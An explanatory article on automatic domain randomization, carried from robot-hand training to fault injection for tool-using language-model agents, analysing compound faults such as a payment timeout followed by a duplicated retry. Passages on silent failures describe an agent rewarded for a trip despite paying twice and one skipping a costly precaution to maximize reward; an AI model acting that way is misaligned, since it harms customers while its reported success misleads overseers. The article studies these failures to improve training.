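# Automatic domain randomization and compound faults in agent environments

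## Domain randomization, fault injection and the agents they train

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) is a method for training a control policy in a simulator. A policy is the learned rule that turns a system's observations into its next action. ADR randomly varies simulator parameters, such as surface friction or an object's mass, within ranges that start narrow and widen as the policy improves. It extends one end of one range at a time, and only after the policy performs well with the parameter set to that end's current value. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI introduced ADR in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) and used it to train a humanoid robot hand entirely in simulation.

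Automatic domain randomization carries over to software. A language model that books travel or edits a database works through tools that can fail. A trainer could keep the failures rare and mild at first, then make them more frequent and severe as the model learns to handle them. It is less clear whether widening the range of one kind of failure at a time prepares the model for two at once. Some failures occur only when two faults combine, as when a payment request times out and the retry goes through as a second payment. Few studies address this directly, so much of the answer has to come from robotics and software testing.

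### An agent that books a trip

An agent here is a language model that works on a task by calling tools over several steps and reading what they return. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a weekend in Lisbon for under 900 euros. The agent calls a flight search tool, picks a fare and reserves the seat, then does the same for a hotel, and finally calls a payment tool. An episode is one run from the request to the final state. Reinforcement learning runs many episodes and rewards the ones that end well, which in this example means the right bookings and a single charge.

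A fault is a departure from normal tool behaviour. The flight search may return only half its list (a truncated reply), the hotel tool may reject a call because too many have arrived in the last minute (a rate limit), or the payment tool may take so long that the client stops waiting (a timeout). A network may also deliver one request twice. A fault's severity is the value of one parameter, such as the share of calls that time out or the length of a delay in seconds. A compound fault is two or more faults in one episode, whether or not they interact. Faults interact if their joint effect differs from what their separate effects predict.

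The agent sees only what its tools return. If a payment request times out, the payment may or may not have gone through, and the agent's transcript is the same in both cases. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions from partial observations because the true state of the world is hidden.

### Injecting faults and randomizing environments

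Fault injection means deliberately causing faults under controlled conditions to test or train a system. The test harness in *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) intercepts a model's first tool call, returns an error in place of the real result, and scores the model's next turn. The error is a timeout, a rate limit, an authentication failure, a server error, a garbled reply or a notice that a parameter is no longer valid. Every run has an error at the first call, so that differences between results reflect the kind of error and not its position. Similar faults occur in real systems. In one documented case, a client in LangChain, a framework for building agents, has no default limit on how long it waits for a slow tool.

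Domain randomization addresses a different problem, the gap between a simulator and the world it imitates. A policy trained in one simulated environment can come to depend on details that the real environment lacks. Domain randomization instead trains the policy in many variants with randomly drawn parameters, in the hope that the real environment falls somewhere among them. In the Rubik's cube project, a vision model trained without randomization estimated the cube's orientation with an error of about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

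In ordinary domain randomization, an engineer picks the ranges by hand and they stay fixed throughout training, whereas ADR automates the choice. Ranges that are too narrow miss the real system, and very wide ones can make the task unlearnable from the start.

### How ADR widens a range

Let λ = (λ_1, …, λ_d) stand for the d parameters of the simulator, so that one choice of λ defines one environment. Each parameter has a lower bound φ_i^L and an upper bound φ_i^H. ADR draws the parameter uniformly between them, independently of all the others, which makes the distribution over environments a product:

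P_φ(λ) = U(φ_1^L, φ_1^H) × U(φ_2^L, φ_2^H) × … × U(φ_d^L, φ_d^H)

The permitted environments therefore fill a box with 2d faces, and moving one bound moves one face.

The box starts as a single point. For the hand, Akkaya and colleagues set both bounds of every parameter to a value calibrated on the physical robot. In each episode, the system draws all parameters from their current ranges. With probability 1 − p_b, it trains on the result. With probability p_b, the boundary-sampling probability, it runs what can be called a boundary test. It picks one parameter at random, chooses that parameter's lower or upper bound with equal probability, and replaces the drawn value with the bound. The policy then runs in that environment, and its score goes into a buffer kept for that bound alone.

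Once the buffer holds m scores, ADR averages them, empties the buffer and compares the average with two thresholds. At or above t_H, the bound moves outward by a step Δ; at or below t_L, it moves inward by the same step. Anything in between leaves it where it was. (The printed pseudocode adds Δ for both kinds of bound, but widening at a lower bound means subtracting it.)

The published settings for the hand policies were p_b = 0.5, m = 240, Δ = 0.02, t_H = 20 and t_L = 10, with a cap of 4.0 on any bound. The score was the number of goals the hand reached before it dropped the object or ran out of time, and an episode ended after 50 goals. The range therefore widened when a policy scored 20 out of a possible 50, well before it had mastered the task.

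A step of 0.02 changes each parameter by a different amount, because a separate formula converts each λ_i into physical units. Robot friction is its default value times e^λ, and cube size is its default times e^(0.15λ), so one step changes friction by about 2% and size by about 0.3%. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, the ranges were 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres for the cube's size, 36 to 158 grams for its mass and 6 to 14 m/s² for gravity.

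The settings also determine how many episodes a decision takes. With p_b = 0.5 and 2d bounds, each bound receives one episode in 4d, so collecting 240 scores for one bound takes 960d episodes on average. For five parameters that is 4,800 episodes, during which each of the ten bounds gets about one decision. These figures are calculated from the published values. The hand policy also trained on data from the boundary tests, so the tests were not pure overhead.

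To track how far the box has grown, the paper uses the entropy of the distribution divided by the number of parameters:

H(P_φ) = (1/d) · Σ_i log(φ_i^H − φ_i^L)

This is the average logarithm of the range widths, in nats per dimension. A value of 0 corresponds to a typical width of 1 in the units of λ. The highest value for a hand policy on the block task described below is 0.393, which corresponds to a typical width of about 1.5. The formula uses only the widths of the separate ranges.

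### What the robot hand showed

The hypothesis behind the method is that if the training environments are too diverse for a network of finite capacity to memorize a solution for each, a policy with some form of memory should learn the more general skill of working out, during deployment, what kind of environment it is in and adjusting to it. Akkaya and colleagues call this emergent meta-learning. Their policy used an LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal state carries information from one time step to the next.

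"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" compared ADR with manual randomization on two tasks. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. In one task, the hand turned a block to a series of requested orientations. In the other, it performed the face rotations and flips of a fixed Rubik's cube scramble, which takes 43 successful moves to complete. For each task, one manual and one ADR policy trained for about two weeks with the same amount of compute. The longest ADR runs used far more time and compute.

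| Task and training | Entropy (nats per dimension) | Successes on the real hand, mean ± standard error | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, manual ranges, two weeks | at most −0.348 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Block, ADR, two weeks | 0.126 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| Block, ADR, longest run | 0.393 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42.0 |
| Cube, manual ranges, two weeks | at most −0.569 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Cube, ADR, two weeks | −0.084 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 3.0 |
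| Cube, ADR, longest run | 0.479 | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 22.0 |

The policy from the longest cube training run finished the full scramble in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six. The cube in those trials had built-in sensors for its face angles. The policy never finished the full scramble when it relied on cameras alone.

The block result is cleaner than the cube result. The manual and ADR policies shared their training time and every hyperparameter except the distribution of environments. In simulation, the manual policy scored slightly higher, 42.5 against 40.5, on ranges that it had trained on and the ADR policy had not, but its performance dropped sharply on the physical hand. However, the team had tuned the manual ranges for an earlier version of the robot and did not retune them. The policy from that earlier project had averaged 18.8 on its original hardware, which beats the two-week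 ADR policy, but fell to 4.0 when the team ran it again on the changed setup. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ADR saves the work of retuning than that ADR beats well-tuned ranges. The two-week comparison on the cube is weak because the difference of 2.0 successes is less than twice its standard error.

A further experiment, in simulation only, tested whether the gradual widening matters or only the final ranges. Policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges of four different widths all learned more slowly than the policy trained with ADR, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning.

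The evidence for adaptation comes from simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. The first flip took the longest, and the average time then settled at around 4 seconds, about 1.6 seconds faster. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory or redrew the physical parameters mid-trial, the time per flip jumped and then came down again. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then declined, though the policy never quite performed as well as one that had started with a disabled joint. A small network that read only the policy's memory could also classify the cube as larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy, but it did little better than chance on the cube's mass. These tests used an ADR-trained policy, so they show that such a policy adapts, but it is harder to say how much of the adaptation is due to the breadth of its training.

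### Widening one axis at a time since 2019

ADR has become a standard method in robotics. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework for robot learning, supports it by name, and *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) uses it as a baseline, with a step of one tenth of each parameter's full interval. The name is also used more loosely. In *ADEPT* (2026), a training method for dexterous robots, "ADR" means 50 increments on one shared scale. Whenever the success rate passes 0.4, the settings for gravity, damping and required precision all get harder together. Unlike the scheme in the 2019 paper, this one doesn't test any parameter on its own.

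Per-axis widening is also still in use. *LocoWM* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) used it to train a robot on wheeled legs to carry loose objects on its back. During training, the robot receives velocity commands along three axes (forward, sideways and turning), and each axis has a level between 0.1 and 1.0 that scales its range of commands. At every reset, the system checks a running average of how well the robot has tracked commands on each axis. For the two linear axes, an average above 80% of the tracking reward's weight widens the range by 0.1, and one below 50% narrows it. For turning, the thresholds are 60% and 30%.

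This method is related to ADR, but it widens the ranges of the commands and keeps those of physical parameters, such as mass and friction, fixed. It also judges performance over the whole current range, without holding an axis at its limit to test it. Zhao and colleagues draw 5% of the commands from points such as the corners of the box, where several axes are at an extreme together, to teach recovery from abrupt, saturated commands. Training includes these combined extremes, which are relevant to compound faults, but the decision to widen an axis still depends on that axis's own average.

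### From friction to timeouts

To apply ADR to the trip-booking agent, one would replace the physical parameters with fault severities. The table gives a sketch of one possible choice, which nobody has tested.

| Severity parameter | Unit | Start | What it does to the trip booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | % of tool calls | 0 | The payment tool gives no answer before the client stops waiting |
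| Added delay | seconds per call | 0 | The fare changes while the flight tool is still replying |
| Rate-limit pause | seconds until the tool accepts calls again | 0 | The hotel tool refuses further searches for a while |
| Truncation | % of the reply cut off | 0 | The flight list ends before the cheapest fare |
| Duplicated requests | % of requests delivered twice | 0 | The booking tool receives one reservation as two |

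Gravity can be too strong or too weak, but a timeout rate cannot fall below zero. The lower bounds can therefore stay at zero, and only the five upper bounds need testing, which halves the number of episodes calculated above to 2,400 per round of decisions. Each trip is either booked correctly or not, so the thresholds become success rates. Training for the vision models in the 2019 paper likewise used an upper threshold of 70% and a lower one of 30%.

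Unlike friction, which acts at every moment, timeouts happen only occasionally. ADR would set the timeout probability once per episode, and each call would then time out independently with that probability. If the probability is 10% and the agent makes six calls, the chance that none of them times out is 0.9^6, or 53%, so more than half of the episodes in a boundary test at that severity would contain no timeout. An experimenter could avoid this by defining severity as the number of faults per episode, but the pattern of faults would be less realistic.

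The simulator also has to contain the fault. Akkaya and colleagues note that, for robots, ADR cannot randomize an effect that nobody has modelled. They partly addressed this by disturbing the robot hand with the outputs of randomly initialized networks, as a stand-in for whatever the simulator lacked. A travel simulator would have an equivalent gap if its mock payment tool always cancelled the charge when it timed out. The agent would never encounter a payment that went through even though the call timed out, however wide the range of timeouts grew.

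An agent has the memory that the adaptation hypothesis requires, because the transcript of its earlier calls stays in its context. After two timeouts, it could reasonably start to check its bookings. The argument from finite capacity seems weaker. The hand's policy network had about 14 million parameters and faced more than thirty kinds of randomization. A language model has billions of parameters and may simply memorize a response to each of five fault severities.

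### Adaptive difficulty for language models

Three searches of preprints posted since 2025 found no system that applies ADR itself to language-model agents, though so few searches could have missed one. They did find schemes that share parts of the method.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) has the closest match to the boundary rule. It uses 400 environments that generate reasoning problems, such as sorting an array or solving a Sudoku, each with a numbered difficulty level. Training starts at level 0 in every environment. The system tracks accuracy on problems from the hardest level in use and adds the next level when accuracy reaches 90%. Like ADR, it tests at the upper bound and then raises that bound by a fixed step. However, the environments have no tools that could fail, and every problem comes from a single environment, so no problem combines two difficulty ranges. *MATCH*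 (2026) trains models to use tools and picks training samples near the limit of what the policy can currently do, but it adjusts the difficulty of tasks rather than faults.

In work on faults, Zhou and colleagues train an agent with domain randomization, but they draw their perturbation types uniformly and mention adaptive ranges only as background. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ADR for failing tools. Its training environment corrupts some tool replies by returning an error or by making the output truncated, misleading or padded with irrelevant detail. A second kind of noise makes the simulated user vague or inconsistent. The agent attempts each task several times, sometimes in a clean environment and sometimes in a noisy one, and the system subtracts the noisy success rate from the clean one. When the gap for a type of noise falls below 0.05,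 the schedule makes that noise harder (for tools, more frequent) and gives it a larger share of the attempts, up to half of them.

Using a gap has an advantage over ADR's absolute thresholds because a difficult trip lowers the success rate with or without faults, and the subtraction removes that effect. But the schedule measures only the average effect of a noise type at its current level. It has no boundary test, which would hold one parameter at the end of its range while others vary. Chen and colleagues note that real noise can be compositional and can change over time, and leave both to future work.

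## What a test of one boundary can and cannot detect

ADR moves one bound at a time, but an agent trained with it still meets compound faults in boundary tests. When ADR tests the upper bound for timeouts, for example, it fixes the timeout severity at that bound and draws every other severity from its current range. An agent that cannot cope with the resulting combinations loses points.

Boundary tests make severe combinations more common. In ordinary training, the severities of timeouts and duplicated requests both fall in the top tenth of their ranges in one episode out of 100. In a test of the timeout bound, the timeout severity is already at its maximum, so both are in the top tenth in one episode out of ten. As the bounds move outward, the tests pass through every region of the final box.

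At the very start of training, a boundary test comes close to testing one fault alone, because all the ranges are so narrow that the other faults barely occur. Later, ADR may miss a serious interaction between faults, because it acts only on the average score at each bound and the interaction may hardly change that average.

### One-factor-at-a-time testing

The common objection does apply to one-factor-at-a-time testing, which varies one factor and holds the others at their normal values. George Box's *Do Interactions Matter?* (1989) illustrates the problem with rabbits. A hutch that is empty, or that holds only a doe or only a buck, produces no young. The one-factor plan stops after these three trials, so it omits the fourth, in which a doe and a buck together produce eight young.

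At the bearing manufacturer SKF, Christer Hellstrand tested all eight combinations of two heat treatments, two cage designs and two values of osculation (how closely the groove in the ring fits the balls). Cage design made little difference, but bearings lasted five times as long when heat treatment and osculation increased together. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades, and George Box thought the effect had probably gone unnoticed because most engineers changed one factor at a time.

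Modellers also tend to vary one input at a time. Saltelli and Annoni, in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), describe this as the most popular form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. They object that if every trial moves a single input away from the centre of its range, all the trials lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube of possible settings, and the combinations outside it go unexplored. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With ten, 99.75% of the combinations lie outside the ball, a figure Saltelli gives in a short summary of the argument. With five fault severities, 84% lie outside.

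Czitrom (1999), in *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments*, argues that when there are two or more factors to study, varying them together is more efficient than varying one at a time. Guidance quoted in a seminar by the JRC (2010), the European Commission's research centre, recommends evaluating each input while all the others vary too.

A boundary test follows that recommendation. If ADR had tested SKF's bearings with heat treatment at its upper bound, osculation would have varied between trials and some bearings would have lasted much longer. The average lifespan would have risen, but the average alone would not have shown that osculation contributed.

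Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer defend one-factor testing in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*. They studied an adaptive version, in which the experimenter keeps each change that helps before trying the next. They simulated it on data from 27 published experiments and judged it by how much the system improved, not by how precisely it estimated each factor's effect. They also mapped how the expected gains varied with experimental error and the strength of interactions. Similarly, ADR keeps a widened bound wide while it tests the others, and its purpose is also improvement. An interaction that ADR fails to identify is therefore a problem mainly if the agent also fails to learn from it.

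### Two faults in a widening range

A made-up example shows how much an average can hide. All the numbers in it are calculations, and none come from an experiment.

Two faults each have a severity between 0 and 1. Both severity ranges start at 0 and grow equally, so they always run from 0 to the same value, a. The agent copes with either fault alone at any severity, but it fails whenever both severities exceed 0.6. We assume for now that it does not learn from these failures.

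Nothing goes wrong until a passes 0.6. From then on, a boundary test fixes one severity above 0.6, so the agent succeeds only if the other severity falls below 0.6:

P(success in a boundary test) = 0.6 / a

In an ordinary training episode, ADR draws both severities at random, and the agent fails only if both land above 0.6:

P(failure in an ordinary episode) = (1 − 0.6/a)²

Suppose the threshold for widening, t_H, is 0.8. Success in the boundary test falls to 0.8 when a reaches 0.75, so ADR stops widening the ranges there. At that width, 20% of boundary tests fail, compared with only 4% of ordinary training episodes. ADR has detected the interaction, but only after the ranges have grown 25% past the point where failures begin.

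The choice of threshold matters a great deal:

| Threshold t_H | Widening stops at a = | Boundary tests that fail | Ordinary episodes that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 30% | 9% |
| 0.4 | never | 40% (at a = 1) | 16% (at a = 1) |

The bottom row corresponds to the robot hand's threshold of 20 goals out of 50. A policy that reached all 50 goals in most episodes but none when the two problems coincided would still average 30 at the full range, so ADR would keep widening the randomization.

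Sampling noise can gradually push a bound past its theoretical stopping point. At a = 0.8 the true success rate is 75%, but about 4% of buffers with 240 scores would average 80% or more by chance. Each such buffer widens the range, and ADR reverses the step only if the average later falls to the lower threshold.

### When it takes three faults

Suppose the agent fails only if three faults all exceed 0.6. A boundary test fixes one of them at its maximum, so the agent fails only if the other two both land above 0.6 by chance. Even at the full range, a = 1, the probability of that is 0.4² = 16%. The success rate is still 84%, which is above the threshold, so ADR keeps widening all three ranges until they reach their limit. ADR's entropy, which measures range width, is then at its maximum even though 0.4³ = 6.4% of ordinary episodes fail.

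Let q = 1 − 0.6/a be the chance that one randomly drawn severity exceeds 0.6. If failure requires k faults, a boundary test for one of them fails with probability q^(k−1), and an ordinary episode fails with probability q^k. When k = 1, every boundary test fails once the bound passes 0.6, which is why ADR works well for faults that do harm on their own. Each additional required fault multiplies the failure rate by q and weakens the signal.

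A pair of faults can also go undetected if it does harm only at high severity. If two faults defeat the agent only when both exceed 0.85, 15% of their boundary tests fail at the full range, which is too few to stop the widening at a threshold of 0.8.

### Faults that strike single calls

Many tool faults affect one call at a time, and what matters then is which calls they affect. Suppose each call has a 10% chance of some fault and an episode contains ten calls. The probability of at least two faults is

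1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.26

About a quarter of the episodes contain a compound fault, but they provide less practice than that share suggests because the two faults in most pairs are unrelated. For example, the flight list comes back truncated, and six calls later the hotel tool hits its rate limit.

A double payment may require a much more specific sequence, such as a timeout on the payment call followed by duplicate delivery of its retry. If the 10% is divided equally among five kinds of fault, each kind has a 2% chance per call, and this ordered pair occurs in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of episodes, or one in 2,500. A buffer of 240 scores has a 9% chance of containing at least one score from such an episode.

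Testing the timeout bound raises the odds of this sequence only slightly. Suppose the timeout rate is fixed at its bound of 10% and the duplication rate varies randomly between 0 and 10%. The sequence then occurs in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of tests, so even if the agent fails every time it occurs, its average falls by only half a percentage point. If both bounds grew together, this sequence alone would not stop the widening until each bound reached about 63%, when the sequence would occur in about 20% of tests (0.63²/2 ≈ 0.2). The agent would probably start failing for simpler reasons long before its payment tool timed out on 63% of calls.

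### Four ways to miss an interaction

A test cannot detect an interaction between faults if it never generates that interaction. The *AgentRobustBench* harness replaces only the result of the first tool call, so it cannot produce a pair of faults. A harness that injects faults into first attempts but not retries would produce many pairs, but never a timeout followed by a duplicated retry. Widening the randomization ranges would not produce the missing combinations in either case.

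An interaction can also occur in the tests but disappear in the average, as in the three-fault example. The raw data would often be enough to find it. In the two-fault example at a = 0.75, a buffer of 240 scores contains about 48 failures, and the second severity was above 0.6 in every failure and below 0.6 in every success. A plot of the scores against that severity would make the interaction obvious. But the buffer in the algorithm that Akkaya and colleagues published stores only the score, not the other parameters of the episode.

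Taking the median instead of the mean would not solve this. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), Tiboni, Klink and colleagues widen ranges as long as at least half the episodes succeed. They point out, as an advantage, that catastrophic scores in impossible environments do not affect the median. This helps if the environments really are impossible, but if the catastrophes come from an interaction that the agent could learn to handle, the median hides them even more than the mean does.

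In other cases, the interaction does stop the widening, but only for one parameter, so the limit appears to come from that parameter alone. The two-fault example assumed that both ranges grow equally, but this can happen when they don't. The success rate at the timeout bound depends on how wide the *duplication* range is, because the timeout severity is above 0.6 in every test there. Suppose both bounds are at 0.74 and the timeout bound moves first, to 0.76. Success at the duplication bound falls to 0.6/0.76, or 79%, so that bound stops. Success at the timeout bound is still 0.6/0.74, or 81%, so the timeout range keeps widening, all the way to 1.

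The agent can handle timeouts or duplicates alone at any severity, and only chance determined which range got stuck. The final ranges wrongly make it look as if the agent can handle any amount of timeouts but struggles with duplicates. With these ranges, about 7.6% of ordinary episodes fail, nearly twice as many as when both ranges stop at 0.75.

Tiboni and colleagues make a related criticism, that ADR judges each dimension separately and can update at most one dimension per score. In their box-pushing experiment with a robot arm and 17 randomized parameters, ADR succeeded in 27% of 30 real-world trials and their own method in 60%. They attribute the gap to ADR's inefficient use of data, which made its ranges grow more slowly. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test for interactions, so it cannot show how many failures interactions caused.

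Finally, the success check may not detect the harm. Suppose the travel simulator checks that the flight and hotel are booked and that their prices total less than 900 euros, but doesn't check how many times the agent paid. An agent that pays twice gets full marks. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) calls a wrong, stale or unsupported result that goes undetected a silent failure. In the paper's controlled tests, adding a verifier reduced silent failures to 0.0%, while systems without one returned plausible wrong answers more often. In training, a silent failure does more damage than a missing test because the reward reinforces the behaviour that caused it.

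### Rare episodes are still training data

A fair objection to the calculations so far is that they leave out learning. ADR does not need to identify an interaction if the agent learns to handle it anyway. Every failed episode lowers the reward, which provides a signal for updating the policy whether or not any bound moves.

The numbers support this for faults that affect whole episodes. With five severities, one round of decisions takes 2,400 episodes, half of them ordinary and half boundary tests. In the two-fault example at a = 0.75, that round contains about 173 joint failures. In the three-fault example at the full range, it contains about 223, even though the widening never stopped. More than half of these failures occur in boundary tests, so it matters that the agent also trains on those tests, as the robot hand did. This biases training towards extreme settings, which is useful when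 faults interact, although Tiboni and colleagues object to it.

The amount of training also matters. Akkaya and colleagues report about 13,000 years of simulated experience on the Rubik's cube, so a combination present in 4% of it would account for about 520 years. Few developers could afford a comparable amount for agents that call a large language model at every step.

The defence is much weaker for rare sequences. If the payment sequence occurred in one episode in 2,500, it would appear about once per round. The defence also fails if the success check doesn't detect the harm, since the agent then has no reason to change.

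An agent learns little even from frequent failures if it never succeeds when both faults are present, because reinforcement learning needs some better behaviour to reinforce. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) notes that environments with uniformly drawn parameters look similar but can vary greatly in difficulty. If the agent solves nearly all the easy combinations and none of the hard ones, it may learn little from extra episodes of either kind.

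Training may also fail to teach a precaution against double payment if the precaution requires an extra call. The agent cannot know in advance whether the network will duplicate its retry, so it has to take the precaution after every payment timeout. If 2% of retries are duplicated, the precaution raises the average reward only when the extra call reduces the reward by less than 2% of the reduction from a failed trip. If the reduction is larger, a well-trained agent skips the precaution and accepts the occasional double payment. More training on the same distribution would not change this, because skipping the precaution maximizes the agent's average reward. The trainer would have to make the failure more frequent or penalize it more heavily.

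So the defence holds when joint failures are common, affect the reward, and can sometimes be avoided without too much effort. Interactions between persistent conditions, such as long delays combined with heavy truncation, could well meet these requirements, but one particular fault on the retry of one particular call probably would not.

### Either fault may be severe, but not both

Some combinations may be impossible for any agent to handle, and the shape of the ranges then becomes a problem. In the two-fault example, the agent can handle every combination in the unit square except those in one corner. That corner measures 0.4 by 0.4, so the agent can handle 84% of the square.

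ADR can only describe a rectangle. The largest one that starts at zero and avoids the corner extends to 1 on one severity and 0.6 on the other. It covers 60% of the square and leaves out more than a quarter of the combinations that the agent could handle.

The limit comes from ADR drawing the parameters independently, so replacing the uniform distributions with others does not remove it. If one severity exceeds 0.6 with probability p and the other with probability r, both do so with probability p × r, which is zero only if one of them never exceeds 0.6. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) found that the vast majority of domain randomization algorithms choose each parameter's distribution independently. Tiboni and colleagues replace ADR's uniform distributions with more flexible ones but still draw each parameter independently, so their implementation has the same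 limit.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) gives a practical example of this with two kinds of friction. An object's dynamic friction, which acts while it slides, cannot exceed its static friction, which resists the start of the slide. Isaac Lab's default routine draws the two values independently, then lowers the dynamic value to match the static one if it is higher. If both had the same range, half of all draws would end up with two identical values. The bicycle team changed the routine so that its draws covered the permitted combinations more evenly.

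*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* includes a toy problem that illustrates this limit. An agent on a flat surface has to guess its own position from noisy readings. The readings are accurate near a few centres and useless far from all of them, so the solvable positions form separate regions. A neural network that can represent dependence between parameters matched these regions, but simpler learned distributions did not. The middle of the range could also be unsolvable, which would be a problem for a method that starts from a single workable point and expands outward.

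This kind of dependence also appears in less artificial settings. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a heating and cooling controller on simulated rooms with 25 random parameters. The learned distribution can represent correlations, such as between the effective area through which sunlight enters a room and the room's capacity to store heat.

Some combinations of tool faults are impossible for the agent to handle, while others are merely difficult, and the difference matters for training. Suppose a seat reservation expires after ten minutes. The agent can complete the booking despite an eight-minute rate limit or eight minutes of added delay, but not both, however skilled it is. Training on that combination wastes episodes, but a rectangular training range that excludes it also excludes trips the agent could have completed. A timeout followed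 by a duplicated retry is merely difficult if the payment tool gives the agent a way to prevent the second charge, so it belongs in the training range even if the agent handles it badly at first. ADR cannot distinguish the two cases because both lower the average score at a bound.

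## When two faults interact: a timeout followed by a duplicated retry

Two faults in one episode may be unrelated, they may make each other worse, or one may cause the other. Each case needs a different test, so it helps to distinguish them.

### Kinds of compound fault

Two faults co-occur whenever they happen in the same episode. Suppose the flight search times out and the hotel list later arrives truncated. If the agent repeats the search and asks for the rest of the list, responding to each fault as it would if the other hadn't happened, the faults co-occur without interacting.

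Two faults interact statistically when the success rate with both differs from the rate predicted from their separate effects. In a hypothetical example, an agent books 95% of trips correctly without faults, 85% with truncated hotel lists and 80% with a slow flight tool. If the losses of 10 and 15 percentage points add up, the agent should book 70% correctly with both faults. A rate of 50% would be an interaction, and so would a rate of 80%. The rate can be higher than predicted because one fault can keep the agent from encountering another. For example, an agent that gives up when the flight tool is down never reaches the payment tool, so a fault in the payment tool does no further harm.

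Some failures occur only with a t-way combination, which means specific settings of t fault parameters. For example, with t = 2, the seat reservation always expires when a long delay and a long rate limit coincide. A statistical interaction doesn't require a combination that always causes failure. In the invented example, a rate of 50% would mean that half the trips still succeed with both faults present.

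In a cascade, one fault causes the next. For example, the payment tool slows down, the client software repeats every call that times out, and the extra calls exceed the tool's rate limit. To check for a cascade, an experimenter can remove the first fault and see whether the second disappears. The agent's transcript alone can mislead, because two faults that look like a cascade may share a cause. A single slow connection might both delay the flight tool and make the payment tool time out. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that pass messages to each other. They distinguished the source of a communication fault from the symptom the receiving agent sees, the consequence for later steps and the outcome of the task. They found that one network disturbance could produce several symptoms, and different disturbances could produce the same symptom.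 A simulator that draws every fault independently would generate pairs with a shared cause too rarely.

An ordered sequence does harm in only one order. Suppose the list of charges on a customer's card lags three minutes behind the payments. If the agent reads the list before it pays, the lag is harmless. If the payment times out first and the agent then reads the list to find out whether it went through, the charge is not listed yet and the agent pays again. This is also a combination with t = 2, but it is not a cascade, since the list lags whether or not the payment times out.

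A trip can also go wrong without any fault. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund for the flight. Randomizing tool faults would not prepare an agent for this, because the conflict is between two successful actions.

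### What a timeout leaves open

When a payment call times out, the request may never have reached the payment service, the service may have charged the card but failed to deliver its reply, or it may still be working on the request. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls these cases observation-equivalent because the agent sees the same timeout in all of them, and any check gives the same answer until the charge becomes visible.

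The table shows how often the customer pays if the payment tool has no protection against repeated requests and the retry itself works normally.

| Agent's response | Request never arrived | Card charged, reply lost | Payment still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | One charge | Two charges | Two charges |
| Assume success | No charge, but the agent reports the trip as paid | One charge | One charge, slightly later |
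| Check the list of charges, retry if the payment is missing | One charge | One charge if the list is current, two if it lags | Two charges if the check comes too early |

No row has exactly one charge in every column. A retry may still turn out well by luck, so *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of what models do after a timeout, scores the decision separately from its result. It counts a retry as justified only if the evidence shows that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat will not create a second effect.

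The agent could also try to undo the payment by requesting a refund, but if the card was never charged, the refund may itself be an error. Trofimov and Novikov list this as one of eight anomalies that can arise when agents act through external tools. Three of them come from acting without knowing whether an earlier action succeeded. The agent can repeat an action that succeeded, assume success when the action failed, or reverse an action that never happened. Waiting or asking a person adds no new kind of error unless the agent then does one of these things.

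Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose an agent always completes the payment within some time T when the original request never arrived. To do this, it must send the request again before T. Now suppose the original request did arrive but takes longer than T to process, plus any delay before the charge appears in the list. Until the agent retries, it sees exactly what it saw in the first case, so it retries here too, and the original payment then goes through as a second charge. If the agent knew the maximum processing time, it could avoid this by waiting that long before checking, but few services document a maximum.

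In experiments, strong models do check, and they fail mainly where the proof implies they will. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes in a sandbox of simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment, and used a hidden record of every completed action to detect duplicates. When a write timed out after taking effect, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes and two weaker models in 18%. When the timed-out write was still in progress, the six strongest models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. Their individual rates ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

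These agents had also been told to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, mostly because of the weaker models.

Some agents waited before retrying, but not long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute before repeating a request still in progress duplicated it. Nearly all of them were using a list with a documented lag, and they waited for the lag to pass without allowing for the time the original request might still need. Having a list to check could make duplicates more likely. The six strongest models duplicated about 30% of unprotected writes they could look up but only 13% of those they couldn't, because without a list they usually asked a human operator.

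### Network, client library or agent

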